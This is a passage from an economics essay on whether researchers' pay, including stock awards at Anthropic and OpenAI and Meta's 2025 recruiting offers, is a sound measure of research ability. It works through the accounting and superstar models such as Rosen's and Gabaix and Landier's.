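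Staff costs earlier in the year are consistent with much of the pay being missing from the accounts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives staff costs of $3.152 billion for the first half of 2026, an average of $1.58 billion per quarter. Third-quarter costs were only 8 percent higher, although the company was hiring quickly. New employees whose RSUs depended on a listing would keep the increase small, because they would add to headcount immediately but to stock expense only later. A slowdown in hiring or a one-off cost early in the year could also explain the small increase.

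The listing could produce the opposite distortion. If a quarter of the $32.3 billion is for work already done, Anthropic would record an expense of about $8 billion in the last quarter of 2026, almost five times its total staff cost in the previous quarter. An economist who divides spending by a typical wage, as Bloom and colleagues do, would find a very large increase in Anthropic's research labor even though its staff had barely changed.

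### From $1.3 million to $44 million

At the listing, Anthropic had 1.774 billion options and 1.027 billion RSUs outstanding, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). At the offer price of $83, the underlying shares were worth $232.5 billion, or an average of $43.9 million for each of its 5,300 employees.

Employees must pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise their options. This totals $5.2 billion and lowers the value of the average holding by about $1 million, so it explains very little of the gap.

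Most of the gap comes from growth in the share price. If exercise prices matched the value of a share on each grant date, the shares under option were worth $5.2 billion when Anthropic granted the options and $147 billion at the listing. The RSUs are more recent, and their original value is less certain. Dividing the $32.3 billion of unbooked cost by the number of RSUs gives about $31 each, but this estimate is rough because the two figures have different dates and may not cover exactly the same units.

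The awards also cover several years of work, while the staff cost covers one. The table converts between the two figures, treating the awards as four years of pay.

| Measure | Total | Per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Options and RSUs at the $83 offer price | $232.5 billion | $43.9 million |
| The same, after exercise costs | $227.3 billion | $42.9 million |
| Approximate value when granted | at most $37.5 billion | $7.1 million |
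| Value when granted, spread over four years | $9.4 billion a year | $1.8 million a year |
| Stock expense for the third quarter, annualized | $4.3 billion a year | $0.8 million a year |

By this estimate, about 84 percent of the $232.5 billion is growth in the share price after the grants. That leaves $1.8 million per employee per year, which is still high but much closer to the $0.8 million in the accounts. RSUs still pending the listing could explain the remaining gap.

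Dividing by 5,300 also assumes that current employees hold all of the awards. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, refers to current and former employees, and people who leave a company can sometimes keep their vested options for years. Any options that former employees hold make the $43.9 million figure too high. RSUs are a smaller concern, because those in the count had not met their service condition and employees normally lose such units when they leave. On the other hand, the count omits shares that staff already own from exercising options earlier.

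The share price moved a lot in a few days. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, gave an expected price between $70 and $78 and noted that the shares had never traded on a public market. The table values the same awards at the prices that followed. The price for the last row comes from *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

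| Point in November 2026 | Share price | Value of options and RSUs | Per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the expected range, November 17 | $78.00 | $218 billion | $41 million |
| Offer price, November 18 | $83.00 | $232 billion | $44 million |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $312 billion | $59 million |
| Close, November 19 | $97.17 | $272 billion | $51 million |
| Afternoon of November 20 | $85.00 | $238 billion | $45 million |

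The value of Anthropic's stock rose 43 percent between November 17 and the first trade, then fell 24 percent the next day, but its employees' productivity did not change by those amounts. If everyone held the same mix of cash and stock, these changes would cancel out when comparing colleagues, but they would still affect comparisons between Anthropic and a lab with no public share price.

Some published totals also include the founders. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) values the holdings of employees and the seven co-founders at $433 billion at the $97.17 close, and at about $350 billion after the price fell to $88. The same holdings would be worth about $392 billion at $88, so the lower figure seems to be a mistake or to leave something out.

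### The co-founders' 2025 awards

The pay of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, can be used to compare accounting value with market value for individuals, but the reports of their pay first need some reconciling. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026) puts Dario's total pay for 2025 at $18 million, and Stanciuc puts Daniela's at $16.4 million. Gerut reports that each received $654,167 in salary, plus stock and options that the filing values at "about $13 million combined".

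"Combined" is much more likely to mean stock and options together for each sibling than both siblings together. If the two had split $13 million, almost $11 million of Dario's pay would be neither salary nor equity. If each received $13 million, that amount falls to $4.3 million, and spending on his security explains most of it (Lin, 2026, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*). That leaves about $1.6 million for him and $2.7 million for his sister, which could be other benefits, her own security or rounding.

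Gerut calculates that the same 2025 awards would be worth about $330 million if Anthropic were valued at $2 trillion. That is 25 times their accounting value. But Anthropic's offer price was $83 a share, below the $122 implied by a $2 trillion valuation. The $122 figure assumes about 16.4 billion shares, because Gerut puts a founder's stake of 231 to 244 million shares at 1.4 to 1.5 percent of the company. At the offer price, the awards come to roughly $225 million, or 17 times their accounting value.

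A low appraisal probably explains only a small part of this increase. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, and the offer price valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much. Part of that rise came from new investment, so the price of each share rose by less. A 17-fold increase is about what one would expect for stock granted during 2025.

None of these numbers is a good estimate of what a founder's work is worth. Each of the seven owns about $20 billion of stock from the company's early days, and Courtney Yu of the pay data firm Equilar told Reuters that such holdings are why founders rarely need large annual pay. OpenAI's Sam Altman is a more extreme case, since he owned no equity in the company and earned $76,001 in 2024 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Measured against the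 pay of OpenAI's median software engineer in the visa filings, he would count as 0.3 of a worker. A pay-weighted headcount would be better without founders.

### Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic

The average of $1.5 million in stock pay per OpenAI employee is for 2025 and comes from financial data shown to investors. Across about 4,000 employees, it implies about $6 billion of stock for the year. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* reports that stock pay was 46.2 percent of revenue, based on projections for 2025, compared with about 6 percent at 18 other technology companies in the year before they went public.

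OpenAI's average stock pay was also about 34 times the average at those companies, so their employees typically received around $44,000 a year in stock. Valuing that stock wrongly by a factor of two would hardly change an estimate of their total pay, but at OpenAI the same mistake could change the estimate by more than an average employee's whole salary.

OpenAI's $1.5 million in stock pay per employee is nearly twice the $810,000 that Anthropic booked, annualized from the third quarter of 2026. The gap may come from how the two companies recorded their awards, rather than from OpenAI having better staff or paying more for the same quality. If Anthropic's unbooked RSUs cover four years, its stock pay is between $1.5 million and $2.3 million per employee, equal to OpenAI's or well above it. The two figures also cover different years and different mixes of researchers and other staff.

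OpenAI expected its stock compensation to rise by $3 billion a year through 2030. From a base of $6 billion, that is a 50% increase in the first year. As with any payroll total, the increase alone would not show whether OpenAI had more or better staff.

### Two equal researchers, hired a year apart

Suppose Maya and Tom are equally good researchers, and each joins the same lab with $2 million of RSUs that vest over four years. This amount is plausible, since Tim Tully, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, told Fortune that research scientists at a well-funded startup can receive $2 million to $4 million. Maya joins when a share is worth $10 and gets 200,000 RSUs. Tom joins a year later, when a share is worth $40, and gets 50,000. Investors then buy some staff shares at $60, and the company lists at $80.

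| Valuation of the award | Maya | Tom | Maya's weight if Tom counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant-date fair value | $2 million | $2 million | 1 |
| Annual expense, without a listing condition | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | 1 |
| Annual expense before the listing, with a listing condition | $0 | $0 | undefined |
| Price in the employee share sale | $12 million | $3 million | 4 |
| Value at the listing | $16 million | $4 million | 4 |

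Maya is four times as wealthy as Tom because of when she joined. The difference would be larger with options. Suppose an option is worth half as much as a share on the day of the grant. The same $2 million then buys Maya 400,000 options at an exercise price of $10, and Tom 100,000 at $40. At the listing Maya gains $28 million and Tom gains $4 million, so she would count as seven researchers like Tom.

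The estimates of wealth at Anthropic reflect this effect. Hill, an investment firm, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders held at least $100 million, and that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million. If so, at least 47 percent of staff held $10 million or less, while the average was $44 million. The press describes the richest group as early hires, and CNBC separately estimated that at least 400 of them held $100 million or more. These numbers come from models, since Anthropic published only the total number of awards, not how they were divided among staff.

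People who join a company early can get rich whatever their job. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, joined in 2024 and received options on 1.4 million shares. At $83 a share, those shares were worth $116 million before subtracting the exercise price. If an analyst didn't separate finance staff from researchers, a measure of research labor based on wealth would count Rao as more than two average employees.

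Early employees arguably deserve some extra weight. People who joined Anthropic in 2021 may have been unusually good judges of which research would succeed, and their work presumably helped raise the share price. But every shareholder gained from that rise in the same proportion, including colleagues who contributed little. The gain is therefore evidence that the group did well, but we can't tell from it who was responsible.

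### Which value to use for which question

| Question | Valuation |
|---|---|
| What did the employer expect to pay for this person's work? | Grant-date fair value, divided by the years of service it covers |
| What labor cost did the company record this year? | Expense booked in the period |
| What could the employee have sold stock for before a listing? | Share-sale price, for the amount they were allowed to sell |
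| What did the employee gain? | Value at or after the listing, minus the exercise price and taxes |
| What would a rival have to replace to hire this person? | Unvested awards at the current share price |

The argument for using wages as weights assumes that a lab pays up to what it thinks a person will add. Of these measures, grant-date fair value comes closest to reflecting that judgment, because both sides knew it, or could estimate it, when they agreed on the job. Later changes in the share price were not part of that agreement.

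Grant-date value can still understate what an employer is offering. When a private company's shares are rising fast, an appraisal from a few months ago can be far below what either side believes the stock is worth. If the error is the same for everyone hired in the same month, their relative weights are still right, but the error would distort comparisons between people hired before and after a new appraisal.

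The grant-date value of the latest award also becomes less useful as an employee stays longer. By the third year, Maya is earning 50,000 shares annually, worth $4 million at the listing price, and Tom is earning 12,500, worth $1 million. A rival would have to compensate Maya for much more unvested stock, so the lab has less need to give her new awards. If it gives Tom a large new grant to close the gap, his latest grant-date value will exceed hers, and he will look like the better researcher. To avoid this error, an analyst would need to add up all the grants each person is currently earning, counting each at its original value.

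Stock awards are much safer to compare when two people join the same lab in the same month and receive the same type of award on the same terms, because the ratio between their awards doesn't depend on the share price. Someone with 60,000 RSUs has three times as much stock as a colleague with 20,000, whether a share is worth $10 or $83. The joining date and the appraiser's discount affect both awards equally, so the ratio reflects only the difference the lab chose to make between them. Anthropic's public record is too coarse for this comparison, because it gives a total for 5,300 people and individual awards for only a few executives.

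## What do recruitment and retention packages pay for?

Most public figures for individual researchers' pay come from press reports of companies trying to hire or keep them. In the largest reported offer, from 2025, Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. At $250 million a year, Tulloch would count as about 195 average Anthropic employees if weighted by pay. He turned the offer down, and a company that offers this much may want more from a recruit than research.

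### Meta's offers in 2025

In June 2025 Meta began hiring for a team to develop superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at every task. Sam Altman made his claim about $100 million signing bonuses the same month. According to Kopytoff (2025), in *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence*, Altman had an interest in making a rival look desperate and boasted that nobody significant had accepted. Within days, several OpenAI researchers left for Meta.

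The table lists the main reported figures. The Bloomberg figure comes from a TipRanks summary, the New York Times figure from Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025), the Wired figure from *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, and the Wall Street Journal figure from Jin and Hagey's *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (2025).

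| Recipient | Reported value | Period | Known terms | Original report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | $100 million each | One-off | Signing bonus | Sam Altman | Meta's technology chief rejected the claim |
| Ruoming Pang, from Apple | Over $200 million | Several years | Mostly stock, tied to targets and length of service | Bloomberg | Pang joined, terms unverified |
| Matt Deitke | $250 million | Four years | Up to $100 million in the first year | New York Times | Reported as an agreed deal |
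| Unnamed recruits | Up to $300 million | Four years | Maximum value | Wired | Meta called the report false |
| Andrew Tulloch | $1 billion, up to $1.5 billion | At least six years | Maximum needed top bonuses and an exceptional share price | Wall Street Journal | Tulloch refused, Meta disputed the figure |

Meta's offers may have been large even though it disputed the reported figures. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the description of Tulloch's offer "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any package depends on the share price rising, so the dispute is partly about how to value stock. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also said that many of the numbers were wrong but acknowledged "an absolute premium for the best and most talented people", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*. Meta had a reason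 to play the figures down, since existing staff might ask for the same pay.

### What Meta paid Tulloch

In November 2026 Kabir wrote that a researcher had left Meta in September after a year, having been recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. The researcher is almost certainly Tulloch, but he had refused the billion-dollar package. He joined Meta in October 2025, and NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed* reports that it was unclear whether his new terms resembled the earlier ones. The new terms were still undisclosed when he left, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026).

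The amount Meta paid Tulloch is therefore unknown. If he had joined on the terms he refused, and $1 billion had vested evenly over six years, he would have earned about $150 million in eleven months. The real figure could be much lower, especially if part of his stock vested only after a full year, or higher if he received a large signing bonus. He then joined Anthropic, where he works on making models faster to train and run, according to InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026).

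### Payments to keep staff

OpenAI was paying to keep researchers before Meta's campaign began. Reuters reported that the company had offered a few top researchers $2 million bonuses and at least $20 million in extra equity to stop them joining Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Some had to stay only a year to receive the whole bonus. Others received at least $1 million to turn down the voice company ElevenLabs. These figures come from two unnamed sources, and OpenAI declined to comment.

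OpenAI's "special one-time award", announced in August 2025, is the best-documented retention payment because a reporter obtained Altman's message to staff. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI gives some employees a ‘special’ multimillion-dollar bonus* reproduces the report. About 1,000 researchers and engineers, a third of the company, qualified for quarterly payments over two years, in cash, stock or both. Unnamed sources put the awards at mid-single-digit millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers and hundreds of thousands for the average engineer.

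Altman said in his message that OpenAI had been reviewing technical pay "given the movement in the market". A researcher who earned $10 million a year and received $5 million over two years would therefore have had a 25 percent raise because of what other companies were offering. How OpenAI divided the money is more informative than the raise itself, because awards varied by role and seniority and so partly reflect the company's own ranking of its staff. They may also reflect who was most likely to leave.

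### Buying a company to hire its people

Some companies hire researchers by buying a stake in a startup or paying for its technology. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer and get key staff and technology from his startup, Character.AI. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*). Google also signed a $2.4 billion deal with the startup Windsurf. Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI brought in its founder, Alexandr Wang, but also bought 49 percent of a working business.

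The part of the price that pays for people is a real labor cost, even though much of it may go to the startup's investors and never appear as anyone's pay. It is very hard to estimate because it depends on how much the technology is worth. Suppose a deal costs $2.7 billion and brings in 30 people who each stay two years. The people cost about $33 million each per year if the technology is worth $700 million, and about $17 million if it is worth $1.7 billion.

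A buyer can also misjudge the people it hires. Meta recruited the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, an AI safety startup, in late June 2026 and dismissed them about three months later. It cited a clash of working styles, according to 전 (2026), in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속"*. The price of such a deal reflects what the buyer expected, and Meta's expectations turned out to be wrong.

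### From a headline to annual pay

To compare a multi-year package with ordinary pay, divide the payments a person can expect to receive by the years they can expect to work:

expected annual pay = Σ (payment due in year t × chance of receiving it) ÷ expected years of work

For example, suppose Deitke's reported package pays him the full $100 million in the first year and $50 million in each of the next three. Each payment arrives at the end of the year, and he has a 25 percent chance of leaving after each one.

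| Year | Payment due | Chance of working that year | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 100% | $100 million |
| 2 | $50 million | 75% | $37.5 million |
| 3 | $50 million | 56% | $28.1 million |
| 4 | $50 million | 42% | $21.1 million |
| Total | $250 million | 2.73 years | $186.7 million |

The expected annual pay is $68 million, compared with $62.5 million from dividing $250 million by four. It is higher because the researcher may leave early and the largest payment, $100 million, comes first. If that payment came last, the expected annual pay would be $58 million. With four equal payments, it would be $62.5 million whatever the chance of leaving, since someone who stays half as long earns half as much.

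Conditions on payment lower the estimate of annual pay. If Deitke's last three payments depended on performance targets he had a 60 percent chance of meeting, his expected annual pay would be $56 million. The estimate should also use stock's value on the grant date and not assume that the share price will rise, so it should not count all of the extra $500 million in Tulloch's offer.

*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that offers in 2025 also included compensation for stock that recruits gave up at their old employers. If $40 million of Deitke's first payment were for such stock, removing it would reduce the original $68 million to $54 million. Without this correction, a recruit who was lucky enough to join a startup early would get a higher weight at the next employer too.

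The terms of OpenAI's retention offers matter even more. If a researcher could earn both the $2 million bonus and the $20 million of equity by staying one year, the package would add $22 million to that year's pay. If the equity vested evenly over four years, the package would add $7 million. Reuters mentions the one-year condition only for the bonus, so the lower figure may be closer to the truth.

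All of these calculations are sensitive to how long people stay. Pang left Meta for OpenAI after about seven months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires ex-Apple models head from Meta*. The $200 million headline figure is therefore a poor guide to what he received in that time.

### Research, and what else the money may buy

Even a correct annual figure measures research quality only if the employer is paying for future research. It is reasonable to think Meta's offer to Tulloch was for future research, because Meta knew his work better than most employers know a candidate's. He had worked there for 11 years, and a former Facebook executive told Jin and Hagey that he was known as "an extreme genius".

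High pay could also be good value for a company of Meta's size. Avi Goldfarb, a professor at the University of Toronto's business school, told the Inquirer that someone who raised Meta's profit by 10 percent would be underpaid at $100 million. Meta's profit in 2024 was $62.4 billion, so a 0.16 percent gain in one year would cover that sum. Goldfarb added that it isn't obvious whether top researchers are overpaid or underpaid, because nobody yet knows how much AI will change the economy.

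A recruit may also bring knowledge of a rival's methods. Seven of the 11 recruits on a list Wang published had worked at OpenAI. Someone who knows which experiments failed there can save a new employer from repeating them. This knowledge is worth paying for, but it is different from research ability. It loses much of its value once colleagues have learned it, and a second recruit from the same team would bring less new knowledge. Some of it is also confidential. Apple is suing OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract secrets from job candidates, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

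Famous researchers attract other researchers. Amy Anton, a recruiter at the investment firm Lightspeed, compared them to a star quarterback whom other players want to join. More than 20 colleagues followed Mira Murati from OpenAI to Thinking Machines Lab. Suppose a lab includes $20 million in a star's pay because it expects five colleagues to follow. The lab will also pay those five, so a pay-weighted headcount would count their work twice, once in their own pay and again in the star's.

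Employers also pay to keep people away from competitors. Fortune (2025) reports that Google DeepMind makes some researchers wait six to 12 months before joining a rival and pays their normal salaries while they do no work. A pay-weighted headcount would include these people at full weight even though they produce no research for the company. Meta could also have been paying partly to harm a rival. Jin and Hagey report that Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of Murati's roughly 50 employees after she refused to sell the company, although Meta denied any interest in buying it. If Meta pays extra for a researcher because OpenAI loses one, the extra pay adds nothing to the industry's total research.

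Retention packages probably pay in large part for avoiding delay. Suppose a researcher contributes $10 million a year, and their departure just before a launch would cause a delay costing another $30 million. The lab would pay up to $40 million to keep them for that year but only up to $10 million for a year after the launch, even though their ability is the same in both years. Tulloch's departure from Meta shows that timing can matter in practice. He waited until the company had launched its Muse models and assistant, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026).

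Outsiders cannot easily separate these motives, but comparing employers gives some idea of how much pay depends on who is hiring. Apple did not try to match Meta's offer to Pang. It may have thought less of his work or had less use for it. Meta could also expect to give him more computing power, which would raise the value of his research without making him a better researcher.

### Why reported offers are unrepresentative

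Journalists report $200 million offers because they are unusual. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, told Fortune (2025) that Zuckerberg had called potential recruits with offers starting at $2 million a year. Two million dollars is about a thirtieth of Deitke's reported annual average. By early August 2025 Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least 10, but only a few of the offers became public. An analyst who treated those few as typical for top researchers would greatly overstate what the rest earned.

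These offers also come from bidding between employers, which favors the company with the most optimistic view of a candidate. If three labs think the same researcher is worth $20 million, $30 million and $70 million a year, the third will probably win. It might need to pay only slightly more than $30 million. But if it opens with $60 million to end the bidding quickly, the press will hear about the $60 million, which is twice what the second lab thought the researcher was worth.

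Meta appears so often in these reports partly because many researchers preferred to work elsewhere. According to Jin and Hagey, those who refused to leave OpenAI thought it was closer to human-level AI and did not want their work to serve an advertising business. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that OpenAI's offer was not the best he had financially. Tulloch nearly joined OpenAI in 2016, when he earned $800,000 at Facebook and OpenAI was offering new recruits about $300,000 including bonus. Moving at that pay would have cut his weight in a pay-based count by more than 60 percent.

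## Does high pay reflect a better researcher or more computing power behind one?

Managers at an AI lab know things about its researchers that outsiders can't see, such as who proposed the change that rescued a training run, who found the error that had wasted a month of computing, and whose promising ideas failed. Labs keep most of this secret, so their pay decisions are among the few public clues to it.

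A lab also loses money when it misjudges a researcher. If it spends $10 million on a mediocre one, it has $10 million less for chips or for someone better, whereas a professor loses no money by writing a generous reference for a mediocre student.

Cunningham and colleagues formalize this argument. A lab that wants to produce research as cheaply as possible buys more of each input until the last dollar spent on it adds as much research as the last dollar spent on anything else. Relative pay then matches relative marginal product, as it does when employers bid against one another.

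The same rule applies to computing power. It implies that giving a lab 1 percent more of an input would increase its research by 1 percent times that input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If salaries were also about a third of all research spending, 1 percent more labor would produce about 0.33 percent more research.

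Labs sometimes misjudge researchers, as Meta's quick dismissal of Virtue AI's founders suggests. Cunningham and colleagues reply that spending would still reflect "the firm's own belief about marginal products", and a lab's belief is better informed than an outsider's. If a lab overpays some researchers and underpays others, the errors also partly cancel when an analyst adds up hundreds of salaries.

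This is a good argument that pay measures what a researcher adds at a particular lab. But that contribution depends on the computing power they work with as well as their ability, and the main objection to using pay as a measure of quality is based on this.

### How a small advantage can earn a lot more

Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) that slightly better people can earn far more than their rivals when one person's work can reach a very large market and customers can't make up for lower quality with greater quantity. A singer who is slightly better than the rest can sell recordings to the whole market, and hearing two mediocre concerts doesn't replace hearing a great one. A plumber who is 10 percent better than average can't reach a market that large, because plumbers fix one sink at a time.

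In Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), Anson Ho compares how much pay varies within different jobs. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio is 1.4 for truck drivers. Ho also estimates that Taylor Swift earned $60 million to $70 million from Spotify in 2025, compared with roughly $5 million to $25 million for other very popular singers, such as Ed Sheeran.

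These figures fit Rosen's theory, but they don't show that the differences in talent are small, because nobody has measured them. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) notes that economists disagree about how talent and success are related in the arts. *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri, 2012) argues that superstar pay can arise in markets that lack the features Rosen described, and that small differences in quality may not produce large differences in earnings. A hundredfold pay gap could therefore come from a small difference in ability or a large one. To tell which, economists need a separate estimate of how much talent adds. The best-known attempt to estimate this concerns chief executives.

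### Chief executives and the size of their firms

*Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) assumes that a better chief executive raises a firm's value by a certain percentage, whatever the firm's size. That percentage is worth more at a larger firm, so larger firms bid more for the best people. For example, one manager might add 2 percent to a firm's value and another 1 percent. If the better manager runs a $100 billion firm and the other runs a $10 billion firm, they add $2.1 billion in total. If they swap, they add only $1.2 billion.

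Each firm hires up to the point where a slightly better manager would cost as much extra as they would add. Adding up these small differences in pay from the bottom of the ranking to the top gives the model's main equation:

w(n) = D(r) × S(r)^(β/α) × S(n)^(γ − β/α)

| Term | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| w(n) | Pay of the nth-best chief executive, who runs the nth-largest firm | |
| S(n) | Market value of that firm, including its debt | |
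| S(r) | Market value of a reference firm, the 250th largest | $25 billion |
| D(r) | A constant for how much talent affects firms and how much it varies near rank 250 | |
| α | How steeply firm size falls with rank | about 1 |
| β | How evenly talent is spaced among the best candidates (1 means equal steps) | about 2/3 |
| γ | How a manager's effect grows with firm size (1 means the same percentage at every firm) | about 1 |

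With these estimates, pay is proportional to S(r)^(2/3) × S(n)^(1/3). A firm eight times as large as another pays its chief executive twice as much. But if every firm grows eightfold, every chief executive's pay also rises eightfold, because all firms can gain more from talent but the supply of talent is unchanged. This is the paper's explanation for the sixfold rise in US chief executives' pay between 1980 and 2003, when the value of large firms also rose about sixfold.

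The estimated differences in talent among top chief executives are tiny. If the 250th-largest firm could have the best chief executive for a year at no extra cost, its value would rise by only 0.016 percent, or about $4 million. Yet the best chief executive earns about $44 million a year more than number 250, or 6.3 times as much. Only a firm worth more than about $270 billion would gain enough to justify the difference.

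A simpler argument leads to a similar conclusion without most of the model's assumptions. If a firm worth $25 billion declines to pay $25 million more for a better chief executive, it must expect that person to add less than 0.1 percent to its value.

Applying Gabaix and Landier's model to AI researchers calls for caution, because "talent" in the model means the market's best guess based on a person's track record. Gabaix and Landier say that true talent surely varies more than these estimates do. When employers can't tell good people from excellent ones, they pay them similar amounts, so pay understates the difference in ability. This is less of a problem for labs that have watched someone work for years than for labs hiring from outside.

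The model also fits the years from 1936 to 1970 much less well than later ones. Executive pay hardly changed in that period, even though large firms became more valuable. Gabaix and Landier suggest that companies then may have promoted from within and rarely poached one another's managers. AI labs often poach one another's researchers, so their labor market is probably more like the recent market for chief executives than the pre-1970 one.

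### Superstars at AI labs

Ho's estimates of AI pay run from about $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for the most sought-after people at leading labs, a ratio of about 600. Most of their colleagues earn about $1 million. The figures for most lab staff come from Levels.fyi and those for the top earners come from news reports, so the top of the range is the least certain.

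Ho argues that AI research meets both of Rosen's conditions. A handful of models serve ChatGPT's almost one billion users, so one researcher's improvement can reach everyone who uses it. Hiring more researchers can't easily make up for having weaker ones, because computing power is scarce. A lab can run only so many large experiments, and extra staff don't provide the chips to run more.

The Epoch AI essay illustrates the second condition with a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar would learn something useful from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers would help little, because they would all learn the same two things. The superstar is only 1.5 times as good, but the lab has no other way to get the third insight.

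The conclusion depends on how much the very good researchers' insights overlap. If each learned from a random two of the ten experiments, a pair would learn from 3.6 different experiments on average (10 × (1 − 0.8²)), more than the superstar's three. Ho accepts in a footnote that researchers have somewhat different ideas. The real overlap is probably between complete and random, which would weaken the superstar effect at AI labs but not remove it.

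Mark Zuckerberg has given another reason why more researchers may not substitute for better ones. In an interview quoted in Siegler's *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*, he said Meta wanted a team small enough to "fit the whole thing in their head" and put the number of top researchers at "50 or 70". He was defending very large pay offers at the time, but his point about coordination is plausible.

Competition between labs can raise pay further. Ho notes that automating much of human work could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. If a researcher raised a lab's chance of winning $10 trillion by 0.01 percentage points, that would be worth $1 billion to the lab. Much of this value might come from beating a rival to the same result, in which case the industry as a whole would gain much less.

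### One researcher at three labs

Suppose a researcher called Ana chooses slightly better experiments than an ordinary colleague would in the same job, so her lab learns as much as it would with 1 percent more computing power. If the lab spends $10 billion a year on research compute, 1 percent more would cost $100 million, so it should be willing to pay her up to $100 million a year more than her colleague. If the lab spends $100 million a year, the same skill is worth only $1 million.

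The table assumes that the ordinary colleague earns $1 million at every lab.

| Research compute per year | Value of Ana's 1 percent advantage | Most the lab would pay Ana | Her weight if the colleague counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $2 million | 2 |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $11 million | 11 |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $101 million | 101 |

Ana has the same ability in every row, but a pay-weighted headcount could count her as two people or as 101.

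The calculation assumes her choices affect all of the lab's experiments. If she directs only a tenth of them, her advantage at the largest lab is worth $10 million. The calculation also assumes the lab could buy more chips at the current price. A lab that couldn't might pay her more than $101 million, since it would have no other way to get the same improvement.

The table gives upper limits, since a lab only has to outbid its closest rival. Ana would earn close to $101 million only if another lab with a similar compute budget wanted her too. Her pay may therefore reflect the second-highest bidder's computing power more than her own employer's. Competition has a similar effect in the model of chief executives' pay, where a firm 100 times as large as another pays only 4.6 times as much, even though it also gets a better manager.

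In 2025, Meta offered recruits both high pay and large amounts of computing power. Its new superintelligence team was to have "unparalleled compute", according to Fortune (2025). In the interview quoted by Siegler, Zuckerberg said Meta would have "by far the most compute per researcher" and that this gave each researcher more leverage. He also argued that the cost of recruiting was small compared with Meta's overall investment.

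Meta's spending forecast supports his point about cost. In January 2026, Meta forecast that it would invest up to $135 billion that year, nearly double the $72 billion of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Seventy researchers at $30 million each would cost $2.1 billion, or 1.6 percent of the higher figure. But much of the investment goes to serving Meta's users. If a tenth of it were for research, the 70 researchers would have to make that research compute about 16 percent more productive to cover their pay, or a little over 0.2 percent each.

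So pay of $30 million is consistent with a small advantage over other researchers. It doesn't prove that the advantage is small, because a lab may pay a researcher much less than they are worth if no rival will offer more.

### Value to a lab and ability

A researcher's contribution can mean the value they add at a particular lab or the ability they would take to any lab. Pay can be an accurate measure of that value but a very poor measure of ability. Ana adds 100 times as much value at the largest lab as at the smallest, because 1 percent of $10 billion is 100 times 1 percent of $100 million. If each lab pays her what she adds there, neither has made a mistake, even though her ability is the same at both.

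Value to the lab is the right measure for questions about one lab at one time. It shows how much a lab would lose if Ana left and whether its next $10 million should go to researchers or chips. It can also explain why labs compete so hard for a few people. Removing the effect of computing power would be a mistake here, because the lab's decision depends on that effect.

Comparisons between labs or years need a measure of ability. Suppose two researchers each earn $11 million, one at a lab with $1 billion of research compute and the other at a lab with $10 billion. If both labs pay the full value, the first researcher has a 1 percent advantage over an ordinary colleague and the second only 0.1 percent. An analyst who measured ability by pay would rate the two researchers as equally good.

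The distinction also matters for predictions about AI that can do research. Ho points out that if a 100-fold pay gap came from a 100-fold difference in quality, simulating a top researcher might speed up progress much more than simulating an average one. If most of the gap comes from the superstar effect, the advantage of simulating a top researcher would be far smaller. Ho doubts, though, that the case for an intelligence explosion depends much on this.

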